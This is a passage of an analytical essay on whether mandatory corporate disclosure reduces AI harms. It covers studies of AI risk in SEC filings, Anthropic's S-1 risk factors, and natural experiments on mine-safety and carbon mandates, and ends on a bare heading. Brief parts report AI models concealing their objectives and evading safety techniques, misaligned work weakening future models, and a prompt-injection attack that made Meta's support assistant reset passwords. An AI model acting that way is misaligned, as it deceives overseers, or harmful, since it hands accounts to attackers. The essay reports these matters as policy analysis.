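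Bertomeu (2022), in *Disclosure Paternalism*, adds that investors who are too trusting weaken the pressure on companies to disclose. Mandatory disclosure can correct this, but it also stops investors from learning scepticism through their losses. That worry is reasonable for ordinary investments, but it is a poor reason to withhold protection against a harm that might happen only once.

The larger problem is that the people at risk often buy nothing from the developer. In the example with five scores, customers reward the safer companies. A town whose water supply might suffer an AI-assisted attack cannot do this if it isn't a customer. A developer's disclosures may also help readers judge its rivals, a benefit for which nobody pays the developer. Christensen and colleagues consider such benefits one of the main economic grounds for a disclosure mandate, along with the savings from a common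 format and the value of a binding commitment to publish bad news as well as good.

A mandate would not necessarily do better than the market, because companies can capture their regulators and usually know more than the regulators do about the costs of disclosure. Making companies reveal useful techniques may also weaken their incentive to invent them. In AI, the public gains when rivals copy a safety method, but a developer that expects to have to share the method may spend less on finding it.

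### From a report to a change in conduct

Publishing the $5 trillion figure, whether voluntarily or under a mandate, does not change what the safeguard costs the developer ($200 million) or saves its shareholders ($25 million). For disclosure to reduce harm, someone has to read the report and give the developer a stronger reason to buy the safeguard.

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil 2007) describes this process as a cycle. A company publishes information, and readers take it in and change what they do. The company notices the change, finds that it affects its own goals, and responds. Even then, the response may not help. Shoppers who read nutrition labels might switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat. The labels would then have changed behaviour without improving anyone's health.

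People use new information when it serves their goals, fits the way they already make decisions, and makes sense to them. In Los Angeles County, restaurants must post a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window, where diners see it as they choose. The safety sheets for hazardous chemicals in American workplaces are much less effective. One study found that workers understood only about 60% of the information on them, and many workers could neither change jobs easily nor persuade managers to use other chemicals. The colour-coded terrorism alerts formerly used in the United States were simple, but they failed because people could not picture the threat or tell from the colours what to do. Developers' published risk levels are likely to have the same problem. When Anthropic calls a risk "very low", most of the public can neither picture the outcome nor do anything about it.

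The cycle can also fail on the company's side. According to *Full Disclosure*, polluters have responded to bad publicity and demonstrations, but they would be unlikely to respond if neighbours simply moved away, since that does them no harm. Disclosure can also come too late to affect a decision. American employers must give 60 days' notice of large layoffs, but they have usually made the decision by then. A transparency report that a developer publishes on the day it releases a model has much the same weakness. Better timing can help, as with American mortgage data. Banks pay little attention to the racial pattern of their lending from day to day, but they become very sensitive to it when they want to merge and regulators review their record. California's law creates no similar opportunity, because a developer doesn't need the state's approval to release a model.

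Of the eight American disclosure policies in the book, only restaurant grades and corporate financial reporting have become a routine part of decisions by both the organisations that disclose information and the people who use it. *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) calls this routine use the most important condition for success. This supports the case for investor reporting. Professional analysts interpret company accounts, and managers watch the share price because it affects both their pay and the cost of raising money, whereas impact reports have no comparable existing audience.

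Disclosure can sometimes reduce harm before any outsider reads the report. When American law required chief executives to sign their companies' reports on toxic pollution, some said they had to focus on the total amount for the first time. Managers may also improve their conduct because they expect outsiders to react badly to what they disclose. Studies of disclosure mandates have tried to measure how much companies change.

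### Who could act on a developer's report

Customers' interests differ from those of outsiders. A business that buys access to a model wants to know whether it works and whether using it might lead to claims against the business. It has little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to harm outsiders. Governments are an exception, since they buy on the public's behalf and can write safety conditions into their contracts.

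A developer's own staff can understand a technical report better than almost anyone else. Experienced researchers are hard to replace, and many could find other work more easily than employees who handle hazardous chemicals. Staff may already know most of what the report contains, but a published commitment gives them something to hold their employer to.

Insurers have a commercial reason to estimate risk carefully, and they can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. But their losses are also capped. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion has little financial reason to care whether a catastrophe costs $50 billion or $5 trillion.

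Legislators can use taxes, liability rules or direct limits to change shareholders' incentives across the whole industry, and they can act on behalf of people who never deal with a developer. To do so, they need information they can compare across companies, and they tend to move slowly.

Courts act only when somebody brings a case, usually after the harm, and a company cannot pay damages beyond what it owns. A report can still help a claimant prove that the developer knew of a danger. It can also become the subject of a case, as OpenAI's disclosures have in California. That risk gives developers a reason to be accurate, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to prefer wording too general to be proved false.

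### The case against reporting to everyone

Critics of reporting to many audiences say the duty is too vague. Investors mostly want to know what affects the value of their investment, which gives a company a fairly clear standard for what to include. Unions, local residents and campaigners want different things. Christensen and colleagues expect the number of reportable topics under double materiality to be large, and note that an accident or a protest movement can quickly change what counts as important. Companies also have little precedent for setting thresholds. A developer could honestly be unsure whether its chatbot's effect on how students learn to write belongs in its report.

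Another objection is that managers who are accountable to many groups can avoid being held to account by any of them. A chief executive can excuse missing a profit target by citing the company's social benefits, or excuse ignoring a social harm by citing profits. This objection is stronger against giving managers many goals than against making them report on many subjects, since a double-materiality rule requires disclosure and does not tell managers to sacrifice profits. The rule might even make them more accountable to shareholders because, as Christensen and colleagues observe, compulsory reporting can expose social projects that lose money.

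In the same review, Christensen and colleagues conclude that a disclosure rule meant to change how companies behave needs the same democratic backing as a tax or an emissions limit. In 2010, for example, the United States Congress required companies to disclose their use of minerals that might finance war in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The SEC received more than 700 letters on its proposed rule, 62% of them from the general public and humanitarian organisations. Many supporters wrote about the suffering in Congo rather than what investors needed to know. The European directive largely has the necessary backing because the European Parliament and member states' governments adopted it, although each company still makes many of the important judgements itself.

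The most serious objection is that direct rules would often work better than disclosure. The United States, for example, gives a regulator wide powers over airline safety instead of relying on airlines to publish safety data, because passengers would struggle to judge such complex information. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013), a study of disclosure as a policy tool, advises governments to use other tools when nobody agrees on how to measure a risk, when companies cannot communicate it clearly, or when the responsible agency lacks the capacity to oversee the system. It suggests a ban where disclosure would leave some people exposed to an unacceptable hazard, such as mercury in food.

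Catastrophic AI risk fits at least the first two of those conditions. A law requiring the hypothetical developer to buy the $200 million safeguard would reduce the danger even if the public never read a report. But to write such a law, legislators must know which safeguard works and how much it costs. Developers hold much of that knowledge, and disclosure could help supply it. A detailed confidential report to a regulator may be more useful for that purpose than a public summary, but outsiders could not check whether the regulator had acted on what it learned.

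## Which AI harms reach company filings

Defenders of investor-only reporting predict that a company will start warning its investors about a harm once people can make the company pay for it. American securities filings are a good place to test this because they are public and compulsory, and a company that misleads investors in them risks legal action. Companies have warned about AI much more often in these filings since 2022. They now cover technical failures fairly well but almost never mention AI's effects on public life.

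### The growth in AI warnings

For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for AI-related words in more than 30,000 annual reports (form 10-K) from over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. In 2024, about a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business.

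The team also read 444 sentences on AI risk from 50 companies, including the ten largest listed technology companies in the United States. An average filing had 11 sentences on legal risks, 8 on competition, 5 on risks that matter to society, such as cyberattacks and bias, and 2 on reputation. They found nothing on environmental harm, dangerous capabilities, job losses or the pollution of public information. Large technology companies tended to attribute the risks to outsiders who misuse their models, and rarely acknowledged their own part in creating those risks.

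Fifty companies is a small sample, and sorting their disclosures involves judgement. In its report for 2024, Alphabet warned that its AI tools may "negatively affect human rights, privacy, employment, or other social concerns". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues had Alphabet in their sample but apparently did not count this as a disclosure about jobs, whereas a later study did. An investor would learn very little about jobs from the warning.

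### Matching incidents with warnings

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared recorded AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved to test whether companies warn about the harms that then occur, which a count of warnings cannot show. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the AI system in at least one incident.

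They used Anthropic's Claude models to assign each incident one of 24 risk types from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges dozens of earlier lists of AI risks. The models applied the same types to the passages on AI in the companies' risk factors. A human coder labelled samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages and agreed closely with the main model.

For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company's last annual report before the incident, or any quarterly report since then, named that type of risk. They then checked the next annual or quarterly report after the incident. They also looked for the incident in the company's current reports, the short notices that companies file about important events. Only 1,901 incidents had the filings from before and after that the comparison requires. Of the others, 6,771 involved no company that files with the SEC.

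Two incidents at Alphabet in November 2024 show how the matching works. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet warned of "harmful content" from AI in both its previous and next annual reports, so the incident counts as covered. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which threatened their revenue. Neither report named a risk of that type, so this incident counts as missed.

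| Outcome | Company named the risk type before the incident | Company named it afterwards | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 | 44.5% |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 | 5.2% |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 | 0.4% |
| Missed | No | No | 950 | 50.0% |

In the seven cases where a company dropped a warning, a lawsuit had been settled or temporary conditions during remote work had ended, so these cases are not evidence that companies delete warnings after something goes wrong. Companies also seldom add a warning after an incident. Of the 1,049 incidents whose risk type the company had not named beforehand, 9% led to an entry in the next filing.

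### Failures and social harms

Disclosure rates differed greatly between kinds of harm. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system breaks down, makes errors or is compromised by an attack. They did so for only 4 of 169 incidents (2%) involving what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, which are damage to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

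Privacy, discrimination, toxic content, employment and unsafe use fall in between, with 55–64% of incidents missed. Companies missed 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society as a whole.

The theory of Freiberg and colleagues predicts roughly this pattern. A person whose data a company leaks can complain to a regulator or claim compensation, so the leak can cost the company money. When the quality of public information declines, hardly anyone has a claim. Fraud fits the theory too, although it looks like a business risk at first. Companies missed 42% of fraud incidents, in most of which a user or an outsider misused the system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. The victims bear those losses, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

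But a legal claim doesn't guarantee disclosure. In December 2018 a warehouse robot at Amazon punctured a can of bear repellent and injured workers, and Amazon named no risk of that type in its filings before or after. It had named the relevant risk type beforehand in only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple in 12 of 72. Injured workers can be identified and can seek compensation, but the sums are tiny beside Amazon's revenue. A harm can therefore stay out of the filings because nobody can make the company pay, or because the payment is too small to matter to investors. An impact test would start from the injuries rather than from their financial effect on the company.

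### Checks on the result

A company that warns about many risks will match some incidents by chance. To allow for this, Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year, 1,000 times. If the type of harm made no difference, companies would have named the risk in advance for 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms. The actual figures were 62% and 1%.

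The gap might also arise because different companies cause different harms. To test this, the researchers looked only at the 13 companies involved in both kinds of incident. The difference was still 52 percentage points, compared with 61 across all companies. Alphabet had named the risk type beforehand for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms. The figures were 60% and 0% for Microsoft, and 61% and 4% for Meta. The same lawyers presumably reviewed both kinds of warning at each company, so a general habit of saying little cannot explain the difference.

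The result depends more on how finely the researchers divide the risks. They repeated the matching twice, once using the repository's seven broad domains instead of its 24 types, and once counting a warning about any AI harm as a match.

| What counts as a match | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk type (24 types) | 50% | 33% | 98% |
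| Same broad domain (7 domains) | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

With the broadest match, the gap shrinks from 65 percentage points to 13. The researchers reasonably defend the finer division by arguing that the broad domains group unlike harms together. Under the broad domains, a warning that a chatbot may give wrong answers would count as a warning about damage to the news media. Still, the 98% figure means that companies did not name these particular harms, and some did make vaguer statements. In its annual report before the Turkish incident, Alphabet wrote that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society".

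The study also counts loose matches as coverage. The researchers had two AI models reread a sample of 94 covered incidents, and both found that the company's passage described the harm that had occurred in 89 of them. In almost half of the matches, however, the passage was a general sentence about the company's AI. For example, Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counts as coverage of an episode in which its Bing chatbot produced false statements in long conversations. A stricter standard would find less coverage, so the study's figure of half of incidents disclosed is an upper limit.

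Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that financial materiality is not enough. They would either add an impact test or have public authorities impose fines, so that the missing harms become financial risks. Their evidence supports the conclusion better than it supports either remedy. They observed what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost, so they cannot tell whether a missing harm cost the company nothing or the company failed to report the cost. If companies often hid real costs, regulators could enforce the existing rule more strictly instead. The researchers think it more likely that the harms cost companies little, because privacy and discrimination harms, where victims can complain, appear more often in filings.

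The databases rely on news coverage, which favours large companies and the English-speaking world. The study also could not include private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more recorded incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Among the leading developers, the results apply mainly to Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, whose other businesses are so large that many AI harms seem small by comparison.

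### Warnings that everybody gives

The share of incidents that companies missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but the number they missed stayed between about 25 and 35 a quarter. The share fell because disclosed incidents rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70 in early 2026. System failures account for much of this rise. For social system harms, the missed share fell from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

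Companies generally did not start disclosing AI risks in response to their own accidents. Most seem to have added these risks to their filings because so many people were talking about AI. Allmendinger and colleagues found that 13% of the companies they studied disclosed any AI harm at the end of 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 57% did by the third quarter of 2026. They counted 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a new type of AI risk, and only 6% of these came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company.

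Something similar happened with cybersecurity. Earlier research had found that companies that disclosed cybersecurity risks were more likely to suffer breaches later, so investors could learn something from the warnings. In 2011 the SEC issued guidance on disclosing these risks. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, a 2018 study by Li, No and Wang found that the link between warnings and later breaches weakened after the guidance, because companies disclosed the risk whether or not they were exposed to it.

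Suppose that 20 out of 100 companies have weak security, and that 15 of those 20 warn about breaches, as do 5 of the other 80. Three-quarters of the companies that warn have weak security, so a warning is useful to an investor. If guidance leads all 100 to warn, only a fifth of the companies that warn have weak security, and the warning no longer helps anyone identify those companies. A double-materiality rule could have the same effect on AI risk disclosures if developers could satisfy it by listing every harm they can think of.

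Broad warnings may still have some value. Jiang and colleagues, cited in the incident study, found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. But companies rarely add to a warning after the risk comes true. After 88% of the covered incidents, the company left the passage unchanged or edited it without adding anything about that type of risk. Companies themselves reported only 33 of all 1,901 incidents.

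In April 2026, hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant on Instagram to reset passwords and took over accounts, including the former Obama White House account. Meta had warned in January about "prompt injection", an attack that uses crafted text to make a model misbehave. In its next quarterly report, Meta extended the warning to people who use AI agents and changed "may introduce additional risks" to "have introduced", but did not mention the takeovers, which had begun only 13 days before the report appeared. A reader could not have told from the report that the risk had materialized.

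A company's lawyers may well prefer risk statements broad enough to remain true whatever happens, and the law gives them some reason to. Under the main American anti-fraud rule, investors cannot sue over pure silence, though the SEC can still enforce its disclosure requirements. Presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred is more legally dangerous. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges over misleading statements about the misuse of user data.

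### What companies say outside their filings

A company might discuss AI's effects on society only in its sustainability report or AI principles, and not in its annual report. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched all these kinds of documents, 539 in total, for the same 24 risk types. The documents came from the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. The researchers counted any statement that a risk exists or is relevant, even if the company described no response to it.

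Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risks, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. These figures include companies such as Saudi Aramco and Nestlé, whose silence about AI is less worrying than a developer's would be. The 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the top 100, which include Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, acknowledged about eight risks on average. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users.

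With only 13 developers, one more company would move either figure by almost eight percentage points, but the difference between eleven and two is hard to dismiss. Discrimination has been covered by law for decades, so companies already have the vocabulary and a reason to mention it, while they lack both for misalignment, at least outside the AI industry.

Saeri and colleagues also compared the companies' statements with the views of 272 AI risk experts, who had judged how severe the harm from each risk was likely to be by 2030. They found no correlation between the experts' ratings and how often companies acknowledged a risk. The five risks that the experts rated most severe included the concentration of power, developers racing at the expense of safety, and dangerous capabilities. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged either of the first two, and four acknowledged dangerous capabilities.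 However, 35% of the companies acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks, which the experts also rated severe.

The ratings are forecasts about harms that have mostly not happened yet, and a company could reasonably disagree with the experts. But a reader cannot tell whether a company considered the concentration of power and dismissed it as a risk or never considered it. The researchers also found that 71 of the top 100 reported some measure against AI risks, though companies rarely explained which risk a measure addressed.

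These results suggest that the investor test may not be the main reason company filings omit the concentration of power. The test allows the omission, but the largest companies also left the subject out of their AI principles, where securities law doesn't stop them from discussing it. If the test isn't the main cause, widening it would help only if the new rule also made companies address subjects they would rather avoid.

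### Anthropic's prospectus

Both studies exclude the private developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files with the SEC before first selling shares to the public. Risk factors take up 93 of the S-1's 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

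In those pages Anthropic names several harms that listed companies leave out. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that the company warns advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. Anthropic also warns that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries", a risk that none of the 100 largest companies acknowledged in the documents Saeri's team searched. It also discusses misalignment and the use of AI for cyberattacks and for greater biological harm.

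The investor test therefore allows a company to describe harm to the whole of society. Unlike Alphabet or Amazon, Anthropic does almost nothing but AI, so an AI disaster anywhere could threaten the company. It has also warned publicly about these dangers for years. If it had left them out of its prospectus, investors could later have accused it of hiding what it believed.

Because the risk factors exist to protect investors, Anthropic has to connect each danger to its own business. For example, it warns that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. People outside the company would suffer if those models then caused damage, but Anthropic describes the consequences in the filing as "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", which "could adversely affect our business". Only the words "safety incidents" imply harm to those people,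 and the rest of the warning concerns how regulators, customers and the public might then respond to Anthropic. The company also warns that opponents may use its public statements about AI risk against it in litigation.

The passages on insurance come closest to describing the size of a disaster. Anthropic warns that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Its insurance has already failed to fully cover a much smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

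For an investor, the warning means that a catastrophe could wipe out the company. It also means that most victims might never be compensated, because neither the insurers nor Anthropic could pay. Anthropic has no reason to spell out the consequence for victims in a document about the value of its shares, because shareholders' losses are capped.

None of these passages gives a probability. Anthropic uses "could", "may" and "has the potential to", so a reader cannot tell whether it considers a catastrophe a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million event. Nolan reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, though that estimate concerns AI in general rather than Anthropic's models. The word "existential" implies enormous and permanent harm, but for lesser harms the passages do not indicate how many people might suffer, how long the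 damage might last or how far Anthropic's safeguards would reduce it. Readers have to turn to the company's separate risk reports for its reasoning about such questions, and even there it has described the risk in words rather than numbers.

Some of the warnings are specific enough to be useful. Anthropic discloses that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including its safety research. It warns that misaligned behaviour in this work could introduce weaknesses into future models. It also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. Few companies could copy these sentences into their own filings, and competitors or claimants could easily quote them against Anthropic, so they are good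 evidence that the prospectus is unusually candid.

Reporters were struck most by how extreme the warnings were. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) called them the wildest risk factors in the history of stock market flotations and counted 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing. However, length is a poor measure of candour, since the risk factors of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, ran to 50,400 words.

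The same caution applies to SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's rival xAI. Risk factors took up 38 of the more than 250 pages in its filing, or about 15%, compared with 28% of Anthropic's. SpaceX also builds rockets and runs a satellite network, so its page count does not show how fully it described the dangers of its AI models. A proper comparison would require both developers to answer the same questions about the same harms, which Item 105 does not make them do.

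In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), a business dean at Tufts University, grants that the company warns investors with "unusual zeal". But he objects that it covers the harm AI could do to shareholders and not the harm its products could do to everyone else. He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he created with Oxfam. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and does not mention deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they let a machine do their work.

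On this account, the prospectus plays down the ordinary harms that people already suffer while dwelling on the end of humanity. Some of Chakravorti's examples are weak evidence against Anthropic in particular. He does not attribute the Dutch fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people, or the Polish doctor whose skills declined, to Anthropic's models. He is also recommending his own register. But his observation about deskilling fits the larger studies, because deskilling could spread across a whole profession without giving anyone a claim against a developer.

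Anthropic already has one duty to report to people other than its shareholders. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a wider public purpose, and Delaware law requires it to issue a periodic statement on how it has served the people its conduct materially affects. Chakravorti finds that these disclosures describe the company's efforts rather than their results.

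## Natural experiments: what happened when disclosure became mandatory

Laws have forced companies to publish their safety violations, carbon emissions and social programmes, and economists have measured how the companies responded. In the best-measured cases, the harm fell by roughly 8% to 13%. Other mandates had no effect that researchers could detect, or reduced one harm while another grew. Most of this evidence comes from mines, factories and hospitals. California's disclosure law for frontier developers has applied for less than a year, which is too short for a comparable study of its effects.

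### How researchers isolate the effect of a mandate

If accidents fall after a disclosure law, they might have been falling anyway. Researchers therefore find similar companies that the law doesn't cover and compare how much each group changed:

*effect* = (covered after − covered before) − (uncovered after − uncovered before)

Suppose covered factories average 100 accidents a year before the law and 80 after it, while uncovered factories go from 100 to 90. Accidents at covered factories fell by 20, but 10 of that drop would probably have happened without the law, so the law's estimated effect is a reduction of 10 accidents a year.

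This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that covered and uncovered companies would have changed in parallel without the law. Researchers can check whether the two groups did so in earlier years, but they can't rule out that some other event affected only one group at the same time as the law. The method also underestimates the law's effect if uncovered companies improve because of it too, or if covered companies start improving before it takes effect.

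### Mine safety records

Since 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act has required mine owners that file with the SEC to include injuries and safety citations in their annual and quarterly reports. They must also file a notice called a Form 8-K whenever they receive an "imminent danger order" for a particularly serious breach. Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners don't file with the SEC. The sample included 151 SEC-registered owners, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*.

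Citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change* reports that productivity fell by 0.9%.

These filings repeated records that the federal mine safety agency already posted on its website, but investors read SEC filings, and many may not have known about the website. When a company reported an imminent danger order in an 8-K, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the agency's site. The typical share price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse.

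Mine operators report their own injuries, so the Act gave them a reason to record fewer. But inspectors write the citations, and those fell almost as much, so under-recording probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The Act's timing is a harder problem, because an explosion had killed 29 people at a listed company's mine in West Virginia three months before it passed. The public pressure that followed the explosion may have fallen more heavily on listed companies than on private ones.

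The mine rule uses an investor filing to report harm to workers, but it has no materiality test. A company must report a citation even if the sum is too small to matter to its shareholders, and it can't omit an injury it considers too minor. The result is good evidence for requiring figures on a specific harm, but weaker evidence for a rule that lets each company decide which harms are material.

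### Carbon emissions in Britain and the United States

Britain has required listed companies to publish their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports since 2013. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) studies the effect using independently verified emissions data for each plant in the EU carbon market's register. It adds up the emissions from plants owned by 24 British companies and by 104 listed companies elsewhere in western Europe, from 2009 to 2018. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% more than the others, with no significant change in profit margins. Their emissions also fell by roughly 10% relative to sales, so they did not simply produce less.

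As with the mines, a patient reader could already have worked out the totals from the register. More than two-thirds of the British companies had also been voluntarily reporting emissions to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a private scheme without binding standards. Requiring a total in the annual report seems to have put pressure on companies that the voluntary figures had not.

A sample of 24 companies is small, and the size of the effect depends on the method. In an earlier version of the paper, Downar and colleagues put it at 14–18%. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) put it at about 16% for the same law, using figures that companies had volunteered or that private data firms had estimated. The British regulations also introduced reporting on human rights and diversity, which may have influenced the results. A company can also lower its direct emissions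 by shutting down its generator and buying electricity, which moves part of the pollution to the power company.

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required large industrial plants to measure their emissions from 2010 but began publishing the figures only in January 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) used that delay to separate the effect of publication from that of reporting to a regulator. American plants cut their emissions by 7.9% after publication, compared with Canadian plants, which already had to publish theirs. The paper found no significant fall while the American plants were only measuring their emissions and reporting them to the EPA in confidence.

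Developers' most detailed reports to California and the EU's AI Office are confidential, so this is a warning for AI policy, but only a moderate one. Plants had not measured their emissions before 2010, so Tomar had to estimate the earlier figures. The lack of an effect from confidential reporting is therefore less certain than the later fall in emissions. The EPA was also collecting data for possible future rules and had never penalised anyone under the programme, so a regulator that can order changes may get more out of confidential reports.

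Tomar attributes the fall to plant managers reading their competitors' figures. Plants that turned out to be dirtier than their peers later made larger cuts, and this pattern appeared only when Tomar used figures that were public at the time. Differences in emissions between plants in the same industry shrank by 20–31%. The cuts were larger in states whose senators favoured climate legislation, but Tomar found no strong sign of pressure from investors, customers or the general public.

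The comparison has its own weaknesses. Canadian plants made up just a tenth of the sample, and the main results cover only the two years before and the two years after publication. Cheap shale gas was also spreading in the United States at the time, though Tomar adjusted for gas prices.

The same process could happen in AI. A developer's engineers could learn that a rival's model resists a certain kind of misuse much better than their own, and conclude that the problem is solvable. The EPA made such comparisons possible by requiring detail down to individual boilers and furnaces, measured by set methods. Most of the 766 letters it received on one part of the draft rule came from manufacturers who thought this was too much detail, partly because of what it might reveal to competitors.

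### Europe's earlier directive

The EU's Non-Financial Reporting Directive, which the CSRD replaced, is a closer precedent for double materiality than mining or carbon disclosure, which each involve one kind of harm. From the 2017 financial year, it required large listed companies, banks and insurers to report on the environment, employees, human rights and corruption. It set no compulsory indicators, and a company could leave out a topic if it explained why.

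*Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* (Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann, 2022) found that companies covered by the EU's reporting directive increased their social responsibility activities, and began to do so before it took force. But almost a third of the European sample was British, and Britain's Modern Slavery Act, passed in 2015, may explain some of the increase. *Does mandating corporate social and environmental disclosure improve social and environmental performance* (de Villiers, Dumay and colleagues, 2025) left out British companies and followed 358 European and 470 American ones from 2009 to 2020. European performance rose gradually throughout, no faster than American performance, and did not jump when the EU adopted the directive or when it took force. When the study added the British companies back, it found a weak improvement in social performance.

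They conclude that the directive failed and suggest that disclosure mandates are unlikely to improve practice anywhere. The second conclusion goes too far. The British law they blame for the earlier result works mainly by requiring companies to publish a statement, so if it did improve British companies' conduct, that would be evidence in favour of disclosure. The mine and carbon studies are also evidence that mandates can improve practice.

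Ernst's *Corporate environmental performance under the NFRD* examined physical quantities and found a more favourable result. Using 15,414 annual observations of European and American companies from 2010 to 2021, Ernst estimated that the directive cut greenhouse gas emissions by 14–22%. Waste also fell. The reductions came largely from sectors such as finance and health care. The energy, materials and utilities sectors, which pollute most, showed no significant fall in total emissions, although energy companies' direct emissions declined.

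The size of this estimate is open to doubt because the data provider filled gaps with its own model and carbon prices in Europe rose steeply towards the end of the period. When Ernst ran the same test on Japanese and Swiss companies, which were outside the directive, their emissions also appeared to fall. Ernst sets that result aside because those companies were already on a different path before 2016. The pattern across sectors is more informative. Heavy polluters had the most to disclose, but they would have had to rebuild their plants to cut emissions. A developer may face a similar choice if the capability that makes its model dangerous is also what customers pay for.

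Ernst also found that American companies with European subsidiaries cut their emissions by about 19% relative to purely domestic ones. That would be encouraging for a law meant to reach American developers, but the companies with subsidiaries were much larger, and large multinationals may have been under pressure to cut emissions for other reasons.

No comparable results exist yet for the CSRD. The first companies reported under it in 2025, and Ernst leaves its effects to future research. The law's narrowing may eventually help researchers measure those effects by letting them compare companies just above 1,000 employees with similar ones that no longer have to report.

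### China's two mandates

In 2008 China required companies in two stock market indices to publish social responsibility reports, but gave little guidance on their content and did not require the companies to spend anything. Chen, Hung and Wang (2018) compared these companies with others from 2006 to 2011 and found that their profitability fell, while pollution fell in the cities where these companies were concentrated. In the most affected cities, industrial wastewater dropped by 28% and sulphur dioxide by 24%, according to HKUST's *CSR When Companies Pay and Society Benefits* (2019).

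State-owned companies accounted for most of the lost profit, and privately owned ones for most of the reduction in pollution. The researchers attribute this to managers of state companies spending more, but less efficiently. The pollution figures cover whole cities, not the companies themselves, and China was also pursuing national targets for sulphur dioxide in those years, so the link to disclosure is less direct than in the carbon studies.

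Eight years later, a second natural experiment involved the same group of companies and had a worse outcome. In 2016 the securities regulator told all listed companies to disclose their contributions to President Xi Jinping's campaign against poverty. Companies that already published social responsibility reports also had to include the figures in those reports, in a standard format that applied to no other topic. *The Externalities of ESG Disclosure* (Jiang, Kang and Liang, 2024) found that these companies increased their donations by about $500,000 more than other listed companies did. They also released 5,258 more tons of toxic pollutants on average.

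The extra pollution came mainly from companies that were short of money or faced strong competition. Total investment did not change significantly, so Jiang and colleagues believe companies moved money from pollution control to the issue officials were watching. The companies then received more subsidies and more loans from state banks.

China's politics limit how far either result applies elsewhere. *Does Disclosure Mandate Affect Firms Contribution to Poverty Alleviation* notes that companies there often respond to disclosure rules for political more than economic reasons. But companies with fixed budgets face the same temptation anywhere. If a law made developers publish detailed results on biological weapons and asked only for a general paragraph on fraud, a developer might well move staff from fraud to biological risk. That could be the right decision, since biological weapons are a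 far graver threat, but legislators should make it deliberately.

### Surgeons, minerals and forced labour

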